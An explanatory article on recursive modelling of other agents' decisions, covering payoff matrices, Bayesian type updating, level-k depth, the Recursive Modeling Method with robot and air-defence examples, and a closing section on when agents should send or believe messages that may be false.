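# Recursive modelling of other agents' decisions: coordinating with partners who may be unreliable or deceptive

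## What it means to model another agent's decisions

Recursive modelling is a way of predicting what another agent will do by working through what it believes, what it wants, how it chooses, and what it expects the predicting agent to do. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person, a robot or a program. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on several parties. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) cite early versions in artificial intelligence from 1986 and 1991. They consider such models most necessary where agents must work together without an agreed protocol or a way to communicate.

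When a couple lose each other in a department store, each has to predict where the other will go. The economist Thomas Schelling used this case in 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through a version with spouses called Liz and Robert. Liz wants to go wherever Robert goes, and Robert wants to go wherever Liz goes. To predict where he will go, Liz has to work out where he expects her to be, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to be, and so on with no natural stopping point.

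Opponents face the same regress. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* retells a chase that fascinated the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and Moriarty, following in a hired carriage, must decide where to get off. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees that, he should get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on. Unlike Liz and Robert, Holmes and Moriarty cannot settle on a place that suits them both, because any firm prediction gives one of them a reason to do something else.

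### Payoffs and best responses

Suppose the store has two plausible meeting places, the coffee bar and the entrance, and both spouses would rather meet at the coffee bar. A payoff matrix lists what each agent gets from every combination of actions. In each cell below, Liz's payoff comes first.

| | Robert: coffee bar | Robert: entrance |
|---|---|---|
| **Liz: coffee bar** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Liz: entrance** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

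These are the payoffs of a standard game called HiLo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) analyses. Liz does not know where Robert will go, so she weighs each payoff by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions *b*, *p*(*b*) is the probability of each, and *u* is the payoff. If Liz thinks Robert will go to the coffee bar with probability *p*, going there is worth 2*p* to her and going to the entrance is worth 1 − *p*. Her best response, the action with the highest expected utility given her prediction, is the coffee bar whenever *p* is above 1/3.

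The same calculation applies to any uncertain event, including another person's decision. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, argues that other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as natural disasters are, and that their preferences matter only because they help to predict those acts. On this view, the only difficulty is finding a good value for *p*.

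### Types and Bayes' rule

The modelling agent can derive *p* from a list of possible partner types. A type is a complete description of how the partner might choose, and the agent spreads its belief over several of them. Suppose Liz considers two types: a coffee-loving Robert, who goes to the coffee bar with probability 0.8, and an impatient Robert, who goes there with probability 0.2. She initially considers the two types equally likely, so she assigns a probability of 0.5 to Robert going to the coffee bar. She goes there herself, but it turns out that Robert waited at the entrance.

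Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a type after an observed action:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) · P(type) / P(action),

where P(action) is the overall probability of the action, averaged over all the types. For the impatient Robert this is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Next time Liz's prediction for the coffee bar is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, just under the threshold of 1/3, and her best response switches to the entrance (0.68 against 0.64). Albrecht and Stone note that such beliefs can often pick out the right type after only a few observations, provided that the list contains the true type or something close to it. If it does not, the rule still shares out all the probability, only now among wrong descriptions.

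Both of these Roberts act out of habit. Liz's model of them is sub-intentional, meaning that it predicts Robert's behaviour without treating him as someone who reasons. An intentional model treats him as maximising his own expected utility, so his type has to include his beliefs. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines a type this way, as an agent's fixed characteristics (such as its utility function and senses) together with its beliefs, which may include beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

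Liz can predict Robert's action from his prediction of hers. Suppose, using a pair of types from the Encyclopedia's entry on game theory, that she thinks Robert is equally likely to be certain she will go to the coffee bar or to give it a probability of only 0.2. If he is certain, his best response is to go to the coffee bar. If he is doubtful, he expects a payoff of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from the coffee bar and 0.8 from the entrance, so he goes to the entrance. Liz therefore predicts with probability 0.5 that Robert will go to the coffee bar, which is high enough for her to go there.

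### Two ways out of the regress

None of this explains where Robert's own beliefs come from, and trying to explain them starts the same chain of reasoning again. Common knowledge would solve the problem. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from shared knowledge with the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who does. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge.

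An agent's behaviour can depend on what it knows about other agents' knowledge. Suppose exactly two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both already knew that someone was messy, but neither knew that the other knew. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then infers that her own face is messy, because the other would have wiped hers at the first ring if she had seen only clean faces. Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

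If it is common knowledge that Liz and Robert will both go to the coffee bar, every question in the chain has the same answer. Game theorists generalise this idea and look for an equilibrium, in which all the predictions and choices are consistent. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. The store game has two such equilibria without randomness, one at each meeting place, and a third in which each spouse goes to the coffee bar with probability 1/3, which leaves the other indifferent between the two places. If we score Holmes and Moriarty's chase simply as a win for one and a loss for the other, the only equilibrium is for each to pick a station at random with equal odds.

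Alon and colleagues write that Nash equilibrium requires common knowledge of the world and of others' behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, it is enough for two players that each plays a best response to a correct belief about what the other will do. Common knowledge that everyone is rational is neither necessary nor sufficient. Results for three or more players do assume common knowledge, along with a shared starting belief. The two-player condition is still demanding, because the beliefs must be correct. If Liz is sure that Robert will be at the entrance while he is sure that she will be at the coffee bar, each plays a best response to a false belief and they miss each other. Critics have asked since the 1980s how players who choose simultaneously could come to have correct beliefs about each other's choices. The usual answer is shared history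 or convention, which is plausible for a long-married couple but much less so for two machines that have never met.

Equilibrium can also accommodate uncertainty about the partner. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) lets players be unsure of one another's payoffs, options and information. For most of the paper, it assumes that their probabilities are mutually consistent. In the games that grew out of this work, every player's type is drawn from a distribution that is common knowledge. Albrecht and Stone say this allows elegant analysis but is rather impractical for a designer whose agent will encounter unfamiliar agents.

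Their alternative is to cut the nesting off at a fixed depth. The modeller stipulates what an agent at the bottom does, computes the best response to that, then the best response to that response, and carries on up to the agent that has to act. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write the step as

*a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)),

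where *a*(*k*) is the action of an agent at depth *k* and BR stands for best response. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road show what follows. They pass safely only if they pull over to different sides, and we can suppose that a driver at the bottom always takes the north side.

| Depth | Expects the other driver to take | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction | north |
| 1 | north | south |
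| 2 | south | north |
| 3 | north | south |

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that partners' depths of recursive modelling need to be compatible. In their example, a driver at depth 1 passes safely if the other driver is at depth 0 or 2, but two drivers at depth 1 both go south and collide.

This method does not require common knowledge, but it makes other assumptions. The agent must know its partner's payoffs, or at least have probabilities for them, and it must start from the right assumption about how drivers at the lowest level behave. If those drivers favoured the south side, every entry in the table would flip. The agent also assumes that its partner is rational and reasons exactly one step less deeply than it does. Two agents who both assume this cannot both be right. Some versions relax the assumption by assigning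 probabilities to all the shallower depths or, as in the Recursive Modeling Method of the 1990s, to several models of the partner.

The division between the two approaches is not absolute. The standard framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, but Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Harsanyi's types to players who reason to a finite depth. A long finite chain is not always a good approximation of an infinite one, because game theorists have built coordination problems in which the two lead to different choices however long the finite chain is. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, suggest that for people, two or three levels may be enough in practice, or confidence above 90 per cent at each level rather than certainty.

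Stopping the recursion early can even benefit the players. Dafoe and colleagues consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate. If the number of rounds is fixed, defection in the last round is certain, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument reaches the first round only if the players have at least as many levels of mutual knowledge as there are rounds. With fewer levels, cooperation can survive.

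### One scale of depth

Researchers number these levels differently, which makes their results easy to misread. From here on, depth means the number of decision-makers nested in a model. An agent at depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings, an agent at depth 1 models a depth-0 partner, and so on. Mu and colleagues call depth *k* ToM-*k*, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about mental states. The levels in economists' "level-*k*" models also match this scale. Alon and colleagues use DoM, for "depth of mentalising", and start counting at −1, so DoM(*k*) is depth *k* + 1.

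| Depth | The agent's model of its partner | Mu and colleagues | Alon and colleagues | Level-*k* models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; part of the surroundings | ToM-0 | DoM(−1) | level 0 |
| 1 | a depth-0 agent | ToM-1 | DoM(0) | level 1 |
| 2 | a depth-1 agent | ToM-2 | DoM(1) | level 2 |

The definitions behind these labels differ more at the lowest level. A ToM-0 agent picks whatever looks best given the state of its environment. A DoM(−1) agent reacts to its partner's last move, and a level-0 player in economics often chooses at random.

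Depth is also hard to infer from behaviour. Drivers at depths 0 and 2 both go north, so watching them on that road cannot tell them apart. Zhang and Sarkar found the same flaw in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to test language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In the game, two players divide a pool of items. If a depth-0 player claims some bundle, the best response at depth 1 is to claim everything else, and the best response to that, at depth 2, is to claim the original bundle.

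Counting the nested clauses in a question is also an unreliable way to tell how much nested reasoning it requires. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that many test questions of the form "what does A think that B thinks" have shortcuts that need less nesting than the wording implies. On questions without such shortcuts, the average accuracy of four leading language models fell from 73.5 per cent at one level of belief to 20.0 per cent at four, and human participants also struggled.

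### Partners who err, change plan or deceive

Even a model of the right depth can fail, because the partner may not do what it predicts. Robert might mean to go to the coffee bar but take the wrong escalator. If Liz's description of him had given the coffee bar a probability of 1, that one mistake would reduce the description's probability to zero. No later evidence could raise it again, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The description therefore needs to allow for mistakes, as the figure of 0.8 did. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) makes the same allowance for level-*k* players, with a parameter from 0 to 1 that sets how much error to tolerate in both their beliefs and their choices.

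A change of plan causes a different problem, because evidence that was sound when gathered goes out of date. Each time Liz finds Robert at the coffee bar, the odds that he is the coffee-loving type quadruple, so after five meetings they have gone from even to 1,024 to 1. If he then stops liking coffee, Liz will miss him six times before her best response changes. One remedy is to give recent observations more weight. Albrecht and Stone describe a program that does this to follow shifts in a video-game player's style.

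In both cases Robert is an unreliable partner: he upsets Liz's predictions without meaning to mislead her. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief in another agent in order to gain from it. Robert has no motive for that here, since the spouses' payoffs are identical. Players do have a motive in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1.5 and the swerver gets 0.5; each gets 1 if both swerve, and nothing if neither does. Swerving is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to go straight. A cautious driver therefore gains by pretending to be a reckless one who would never swerve, and he only has to push his opponent's estimate above 50%.

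Deceiving a partner on purpose requires recursive modelling. According to Alon and colleagues, a deceiver has to know which actions will create or reinforce a false belief and which would reveal its real intentions, so it needs a model of a partner who is forming beliefs about it. If the victim is at depth 1, the deceiver is at depth 2 or more, whereas slips and changes of mind require no depth. The victim generally cannot work out what a deeper partner intends, because an accurate model of that partner would have to include the victim itself. More observation helps with a partner who makes mistakes, and fresh observation helps with one who has changed their mind. But a deceiver chooses what its victim observes. If the victim's list of possible partner types leaves out the deceiver, the victim becomes easier to steer the more faithfully it applies Bayes' rule.

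## Two scouting robots: the Recursive Modeling Method

Researchers first built the Recursive Modeling Method (RMM) in 1991 to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor. *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) gave it a precise form. Engineers who design multi-machine systems usually write rules in advance for who does what. RMM is for situations that no rule covers. The agent works out what its partner will probably do, then chooses its own best response.

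Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, quotes the economist Roger Myerson to contrast this approach with the usual practice in game theory, which is to solve every player's problem together, like simultaneous equations. An RMM agent first predicts what the others will do, then solves its own problem. It does not look for an equilibrium or need common knowledge.

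### The recursive model structure

An RMM agent starts from its payoff matrix, in which the actions can be single movements, detailed plans or whole strategies. Because the matrix doesn't show how the other agents see the situation, the agent also keeps a list of alternative models of its partner and gives each one a probability of being right. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee call the matrix and the list together the agent's recursive model structure, and they allow three kinds of model.

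An intentional model treats the partner as a maximiser of expected utility. The models are nested because each intentional model contains a complete recursive model structure for the partner, made up of a payoff matrix and a list of models that the partner might have of the first agent. The two agents' matrices can differ, for example because the partner does not know about one of the available actions.

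Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee illustrate the use of a sub-intentional model by imagining an agent that is unsure whether the thing in front of it is another agent or a piece of furniture. If the thing is furniture, the agent can predict that it will stay where it is. If it is a machine, the agent might predict its behavior from what its parts are for, or from physics.

A no-information model gives all the partner's actions the same probability. The agent uses it when it has no other basis for predicting what the partner will do, and the nesting ends with that model.

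The agent computes expected utilities with the same sum as in the department store. RMM adds a way of finding *p*(*b*), the probability that the partner takes action *b*:

*p*(*b*) = Σ P(*M*) · P(*b* | *M*),

where the sum runs over the alternative models *M*, P(*M*) is the probability that *M* is the right one, and P(*b* | *M*) is the probability that *M* gives to action *b*. For a no-information model with *N* possible actions, P(*b* | *M*) is 1/*N*. For an intentional model, the agent computes the expected utility of each action from the partner's point of view. If one action is best, it gets a probability of 1. If several tie for best, they share the probability equally, and all other actions get 0. With more than one partner, *b* stands for a combination of actions, and its probability is the product of the separate probabilities, because Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee assume that agents choose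 independently.

To find the partner's best action, the agent needs the partner's prediction of the agent's behaviour, which comes from the next level down. The calculation therefore starts at the deepest level, where a no-information or sub-intentional model gives the probabilities directly, and works upwards.

### Two observation points and some trees

Suppose two robotic vehicles are gathering information at a nuclear or chemical plant in an emergency. Robot 1 knows of two observation points. The view from P1 is worth 2, and the view from P2, which is higher up, is worth 4. Reaching P1 takes robot 1 one unit of time or fuel, and reaching P2 takes it two. Robot 2 starts on the other side, so it needs two units to reach P1 and one to reach P2. Each robot can make one observation or stay put. Both benefit from whatever either observes, but each counts only its own travel against that benefit.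 A second observation from the same point adds nothing.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, return to this example and set out robot 1's payoffs as follows.

| Robot 1's action | Robot 2 goes to P1 | Robot 2 goes to P2 | Robot 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to P1** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Go to P2** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Stay put** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

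The 5, for instance, is the value of both views (6) minus robot 1's travel cost of 1.

Trees stand between robot 2 and P2, so robot 2 may not know that P2 is there. Robot 1 estimates a 0.1 probability that robot 2 can see through the trees, based on the density of the foliage and what it knows of robot 2's sensors. It therefore keeps two intentional models of robot 2, one for each possibility. In both models, robot 2 has no information about what robot 1 will do, so both end in a no-information model.

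If robot 2 cannot see P2, it can either go to P1 or stay put, and it assumes robot 1 has the same two options. Going to P1 has a payoff of 0, because the view is worth 2 and making the move subtracts 2. Staying put has a payoff of 2 if robot 1 goes to P1 and 0 if robot 1 also stays put. Robot 2 assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of robot 1's options, so staying put is worth 1 on average, and robot 2 chooses it.

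If robot 2 can see P2, it has three options and gives a probability of 1/3 to each of robot 1's.

| Robot 2's action | Robot 1 goes to P1 | Robot 1 goes to P2 | Robot 1 stays put | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to P1** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/3 |
| **Go to P2** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11/3 |
| **Stay put** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In this case it goes to P2. Combining the two models, robot 1 predicts that robot 2 will go to P1 with probability 0, go to P2 with probability 0.1 and stay put with probability 0.9. Its own options are then worth

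- going to P1: 0 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- going to P2: 0 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- staying put: 0 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

and it goes to P2. Robot 2 is so unlikely to cover the better point that robot 1 should do it.

Robot 1 leaves P2 to its partner only if the probability *q* that robot 2 sees P2 is above 0.25. For robot 1, going to P1 is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds 2 when *q* is above 0.25. Going to P2 is worth 2 whatever *q* is, and staying put is worth 4*q*, always one less than going to P1. The threshold is well below one half because one mistake loses more than the other. If robot 1 goes to P1 and robot 2 stays put, robot 1 gets 1 when it could have had 2. If both robots go to P2, robot 1 gets 2 when it could have had 5. At the original figure of 0.1, robot 1 goes to P2 and accepts a one-in-ten chance of the larger loss.

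Robot 2 is at depth 0 here because it treats robot 1's move as random, and robot 1 is at depth 1. An economist who counts a random chooser as a level-0 player would put each robot one level higher.

### Learning from what the partner does

Robot 1's figure of 0.1 comes from looking at trees, but robot 2's behaviour is evidence too. Gmytrasiewicz describes how an agent can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities it assigns to its models, as Liz did with her two types of Robert.

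Robot 1 starts with odds of 1 to 9 that robot 2 can see P2, and it switches to P1 when those odds rise above 1 to 3. Any observation that is more than three times as likely from a robot that can see P2 as from one that cannot is therefore enough to make it switch.

Like Liz's descriptions of Robert, the models need some room for error. They currently give a robot that cannot see P2 no chance of going there. Suppose instead that robot 2 takes the action the correct model predicts with probability 0.9, and each of the other two actions with probability 0.05. If it starts towards P2 while robot 1 is still deciding, the odds that it can see P2 rise by a factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18, from 1:9 to 2:1. The probability is now 2/3, and robot 1 leaves P2 to its partner. If robot 2 stays put, the odds fall from 1:9 by the same factor, and the probability drops to about 0.6 per cent.

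The same rule applies at deeper levels of the nested models. Robot 1 can revise its view of what robot 2 expects from it, based on which of robot 1's actions robot 2 has been able to see. Gmytrasiewicz's 2002 paper also builds these models into a method for planning over many steps, a forerunner of the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP).

### Air defence, with and without people

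Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee tested RMM in a simulated air defence, and Gmytrasiewicz reports the results. Two batteries defend a territory against six incoming missiles. Each battery has three interceptors, so the two can cover all six missiles only if they never pick the same one. The value of firing at a missile is the chance of hitting it multiplied by the threat it poses, which depends on the size of its warhead and its distance from the territory.

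The experiment compared batteries that used RMM, had human operators, chose targets at random, or chose independently. Each independent battery fired at whichever missile had the highest value for it and ignored its partner, so two that ranked the missiles alike would send all six interceptors after the same three. Over 100 runs, the researchers recorded how many missiles each team fired at and its expected damage.

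The all-RMM team did better than both the human team and the independent team. It was not perfect, because the agents had only limited and uncertain knowledge of each other. The human team did about as well as the independent one. Some operators targeted the three missiles furthest to the left or right, depending on which battery they controlled, which worked badly when the missiles bunched in the middle. Others targeted the biggest warheads. Some considered both warhead size and the chance of a hit, but did not properly allow for what their partner would do.

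The operators were graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering. Gmytrasiewicz expected air-defence specialists would have done better, but their doctrine was classified. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how untrained people handle an unfamiliar calculation than of the best that people can do.

The researchers also paired RMM agents with human operators, and Gmytrasiewicz takes the results as further evidence that RMM coordinates well. These mixed teams are a harder test than pairs of RMM batteries, where an intentional model correctly describes how the partner chooses because both run the same program. A human operator who always takes the three missiles on the left, for example, is not maximising expected utility, and a sub-intentional model would predict that operator better.

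Noh and Gmytrasiewicz (1999), in *Demonstration of Rational Communicative Behavior in Coordinated Defense*, made the task harder, with seven missiles for the same six interceptors and real doubt about the state of the other battery. Each battery began with these beliefs about its partner:

| State of the other battery | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fully working, with long- and short-range interceptors | 0.6 |
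| Long-range interceptors only, so it can hit only missiles above a certain altitude | 0.2 |
| Knocked out by enemy fire | 0.1 |
| Unknown | 0.1 |

Intentional models with different sets of options suit the first two states, a sub-intentional model is enough for a wrecked battery, and a no-information model fits the unknown state.

Each missile that neither battery fired at added its full warhead size to the expected damage, and each missile that one battery fired at added its warhead size multiplied by the chance of a miss. The seven warheads ranged from 350 to 470 units and totalled 2,900. If every shot had an 80 per cent chance of hitting, two perfectly coordinated batteries would leave only the missile with the smallest warhead alone and expect damage of 860 units. A single duplicated shot would raise that above 1,000. The RMM team again did slightly better than the human team. Noh and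 Gmytrasiewicz suggest that the difference may come from how people handle probabilities.

### Where the nesting stops

Unless a branch ends in a sub-intentional model, every prediction in RMM depends on the assumption that some agent's actions are all equally likely. One objection is that both this assumption and the level at which the modeling agent makes it are arbitrary.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee reply that real agents have a finite amount of information. At some level robot 1 knows nothing more about what robot 2 expects, and equal probabilities represent exactly that lack of knowledge. They argue that the infinite belief structures of game theory would do no better, because they would have to assign equal probability to every possible type at every level below that one, which adds no information.

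In the robots' case, the guess does little harm. If robot 2 cannot see P2, it gains nothing from travelling to P1, so it never does better by moving, whatever it expects robot 1 to do. If robot 2 can see P2, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities it assigns to robot 1 going to P1 and P2. Going to P2 is then worth 3 + 2*x* and staying put 2*x* + 4*y*, so robot 2 goes to P2 unless *y* is above 0.75. The uniform guess of 1/3 is well below that.

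Gmytrasiewicz separates two kinds of ignorance that can end a branch. Robot 1 may know that robot 2 has no idea what to expect, or may not know what robot 2 expects. In the second case, robot 1 could treat all of robot 2's possible beliefs as equally likely. One in 16 of them would have *y* above 0.75, so robot 1 would expect a robot 2 that can see P2 to go there with probability 15/16 instead of 1. The threshold at which robot 1's choice changes would move only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

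However, the result of assigning equal probabilities depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose there were seven equally costly routes to P2 and the designer entered each as a separate action for robot 1. Although the robots' situation would be the same as before, the uniform guess would now give P2 a total probability of 7/9, and robot 1 would predict that robot 2 stays put even if robot 2 can see P2.

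The level at which the guess is introduced can matter even more. Suppose there are no trees, so both robots can see both points and know this, and robot 1 can reason to different depths.

| Robot 1's depth | Expects robot 2 to | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | do anything, with equal probabilities | P2 |
| 1 | go to P2 | P1 |
| 2 | go to P1 or stay put | P2 |
| 3 | go to P2 | P1 |

In the third row, robot 2 expects to find robot 1 at P2, so going to P1 and staying put are equally good for it. The answers keep alternating however deeply robot 1 reasons. If both robots reason to depth 1, robot 1 goes to P1 while robot 2 goes to P1 or stays put, so neither covers the better point. Similarly, the two drivers on the narrow road collide when they reason to the same depth.

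*RMM's Solution Concept and the Equilibrium Point Solution* (Vidal and Durfee, 1994) describes how earlier versions of RMM handled such cases. The original version stopped at a fixed level and gave the correct answer only if the agent's knowledge ended there. The next version continued until the answers stopped changing or began to repeat. When the answers alternated between odd and even depths, its designers sometimes averaged them, which gave a different result from the Nash equilibrium.

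A third version tried to stop the agent from committing itself too soon. Instead of giving the best action a probability of 1, it gave each action *i* the probability

P(*i*) = payoff(*i*)^*k* / Σ payoff(*j*)^*k*.

When *k* is 0, every action is equally likely. As *k* grows, the best action becomes more likely. The designers kept *k* small at the deepest levels and raised it on the way up, hoping that the answer would settle at an equilibrium. Vidal and Durfee showed that the answer moves towards an equilibrium but usually doesn't stay there. In one symmetric game, the equilibrium was for each player to choose the first option with probability 1/3. The calculation stopped moving towards its target once *k* passed about 1.7, when the target was still about 0.42. With two players whose payoffs differed, it could not settle on any equilibrium that involves randomising. Reaching the equilibrium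 was not always desirable either, because in another game the target equilibrium was worth 7/3 to each player, when both could have had 5.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee later called the devices for breaking out of cycles ad hoc, and the 1995 version does without them. It treats doubt about a partner's depth like any other doubt, by assigning probabilities to alternative models. In the case without trees, suppose robot 1 believes with probability *w* that robot 2 is at depth 0 and will go to P2. Otherwise, it believes robot 2 is at depth 1 and equally likely to go to P1 or stay put. For robot 1, going to P1 is then worth 5*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w*, and going to P2 is worth 2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − *w*, so it goes to P1 if *w* is above 0.4. This gives a single answer with no cycle, but the method does not provide a value for *w*. Bayes' rule can help if robot 1 has watched robot 2 before, but otherwise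 *w* is another guess.

Equilibrium does not remove the difficulty either. Gmytrasiewicz points out that the robots' game has an equilibrium for each way of dividing the two points between them, and the theory gives no way to choose among them. In the air-defence game, there are 20 ways to split six missiles evenly between two batteries. Vidal and Durfee nevertheless suggest that when agents know each other's payoffs to many levels, it may be better to assume common knowledge and solve for an equilibrium quickly. The version of RMM with explicit probabilities takes even longer to solve than its predecessors.

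### The cost of going deeper

The other standing objection to RMM is computing time. An agent with three partners needs one payoff matrix for itself, three for its partners, nine for the agents those partners model, and so on. Alternative models of each partner multiply these numbers further.

Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, measured the effect in the pursuit task, where four predators on a square grid try to surround a randomly moving prey. Each predator has five moves and the prey has four, so a single matrix has 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 entries. A predator at depth 3 must build 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 of these matrices, which together contain 100,000 payoffs.

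Their solution is to build only those parts of the structure that are likely to change the decision. A predator starts with its own matrix and uniform guesses about everyone else. Before it builds another matrix, it estimates the gain:

gain = payoff of the action it would then choose − payoff of the action it favours now − cost of the time spent.

Both payoffs use the improved prediction. Comparing the payoff the agent expects now with the one it would expect after a closer look would be a mistake, because a closer look can reveal that the situation is worse than it seemed, and the situation would be just as bad if the agent had not looked.

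If robot 1 does not model its partner and treats robot 2's three actions as equally likely, robot 1's options are worth 7/3, 8/3 and 2, and it goes to P2. When it does model robot 2, with the trees in place, the value of going to P2 falls from 8/3 to 2, but P2 is still its best choice, so the modelling gains it nothing. If robot 2 had an even chance of seeing P2, going to P1 would be worth 3 and going to P2 would still be worth 2, so modelling would gain robot 1 one unit, minus the value of the time spent modelling.

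A predator has to estimate the gain without first building the matrix, so it looks up what RMM recommended in similar positions. Vidal and Durfee computed these recommendations in advance by running RMM to three or four levels on random positions. They cut the number of distinct positions from about 4.1 × 10¹¹ to around 3,000 by lumping together all distances of more than two squares.

The results are averages over at least 20 runs.

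| Method | Matrices built | Steps to trap the prey |
|---|---|---|
| RMM at depth 0 | 1 | never trapped it |
| RMM at depth 1 | 4 | 23.4 |
| RMM at depth 2 | 13 | 22.4 |
| RMM at depth 3 | 40 | 17.3 |
| Pruned RMM | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Each predator simply approaches the prey | none | 42.0 |

Pruning cut the number of matrices by almost 90 per cent and made the hunt about 7 per cent longer. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how long a matrix takes to build. Vidal and Durfee estimate the total time as

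*T* = *s* · (*Nx* + 1),

where *s* is the number of steps, *N* the number of matrices, and *x* the time needed to build one matrix as a fraction of the time needed to make a move. Full RMM at depth 3 is faster only if *x* is below about 0.002. At *x* = 0.03 it needs 38 units of time, and the pruned version needs 21.

These figures leave out the work of filling the store. The store also distinguishes situations only by physical position, not by what a predator believes or remembers. That is good enough when all four predators run the same program and have the same goal. A partner whose behaviour depends on its past experience could act differently in two positions that look identical, and Vidal and Durfee list this among the problems still to solve.

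Tasha Kim, in a paper collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) in *ToM4AI 2026*, avoids the growth by giving up nesting. Kim represents all the agents' beliefs together as one point in a geometric space. Each agent's belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and Kim compresses all of these into three dimensions. The point moves as each agent adjusts its belief towards its own observations and its nearest neighbours' beliefs.

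In Kim's tests with up to 40 agents, the time the geometric method took for one update grew roughly as *n*^0.95, where *n* is the number of agents. For a recursive method in which each agent models a second agent's model of a third, it grew as *n*^1.80. Doubling the number of agents made an update take about 1.9 times as long with the geometric method and about 3.5 times as long with the recursive one. With 40 agents, the geometric method was 17 times faster. However, it was not clearly better at finding hidden targets on a grid. With 15 agents, it succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes and the recursive method in 70 per cent, but agents that simply averaged their beliefs also succeeded in 80 per cent. Each figure comes from only ten episodes, and Kim puts the expected variation at about 20 percentage points.

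The geometric method did best when many of the observations were wrong (30 per cent according to the paper's abstract, 40 per cent according to its appendix). In this test, 95 per cent of the agents using it chose the right option, compared with 76 per cent of those that averaged. Most of the improvement came from a rule that gives less weight to observations far from what the group believes. When Kim switched that rule off, the figure fell to 76 per cent. The rule helps when most of the evidence is sound, but it would also discount a single agent that had seen something the others had missed.

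Kim's comparison varies the number of agents at a fixed depth, but the computation RMM requires also rises steeply with depth. The geometric space represents only beliefs about the world. It leaves out what one agent expects another to do, which is what robot 1 needs to know about robot 2. Kim leaves open how to add such beliefs, and lists agents that deliberately misreport their beliefs as a case for future tests.

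## Messages that may be lies: when to send them and when to believe them

Robot 1 had to guess whether robot 2 could see P2 through the trees. It could instead have told robot 2 that P2 was there, but this would have helped only if robot 2 believed the message, and robot 2 would have had to consider that robot 1 might have made P2 up. In *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993), Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee used RMM for both the speaker's decision and the hearer's. Their agents need not tell the truth or believe what they hear, and they choose messages the same way they choose movements, by expected utility.

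### What a message is worth

The value of a message *M* to its sender is

*U*(*M*) = EU(best action after sending *M*) − EU(best action without sending it).

The sender finds both terms by solving its recursive model structure twice, once with what the hearer knows now and once with what the hearer would know after receiving *M*. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's later paper on rational communication illustrates the definition with two agents assembling a bicycle from parts scattered around a garage. One agent gains by telling the other where the front wheel is, but gains nothing by telling it the temperature of Alpha Centauri, because that wouldn't change what either of them does.

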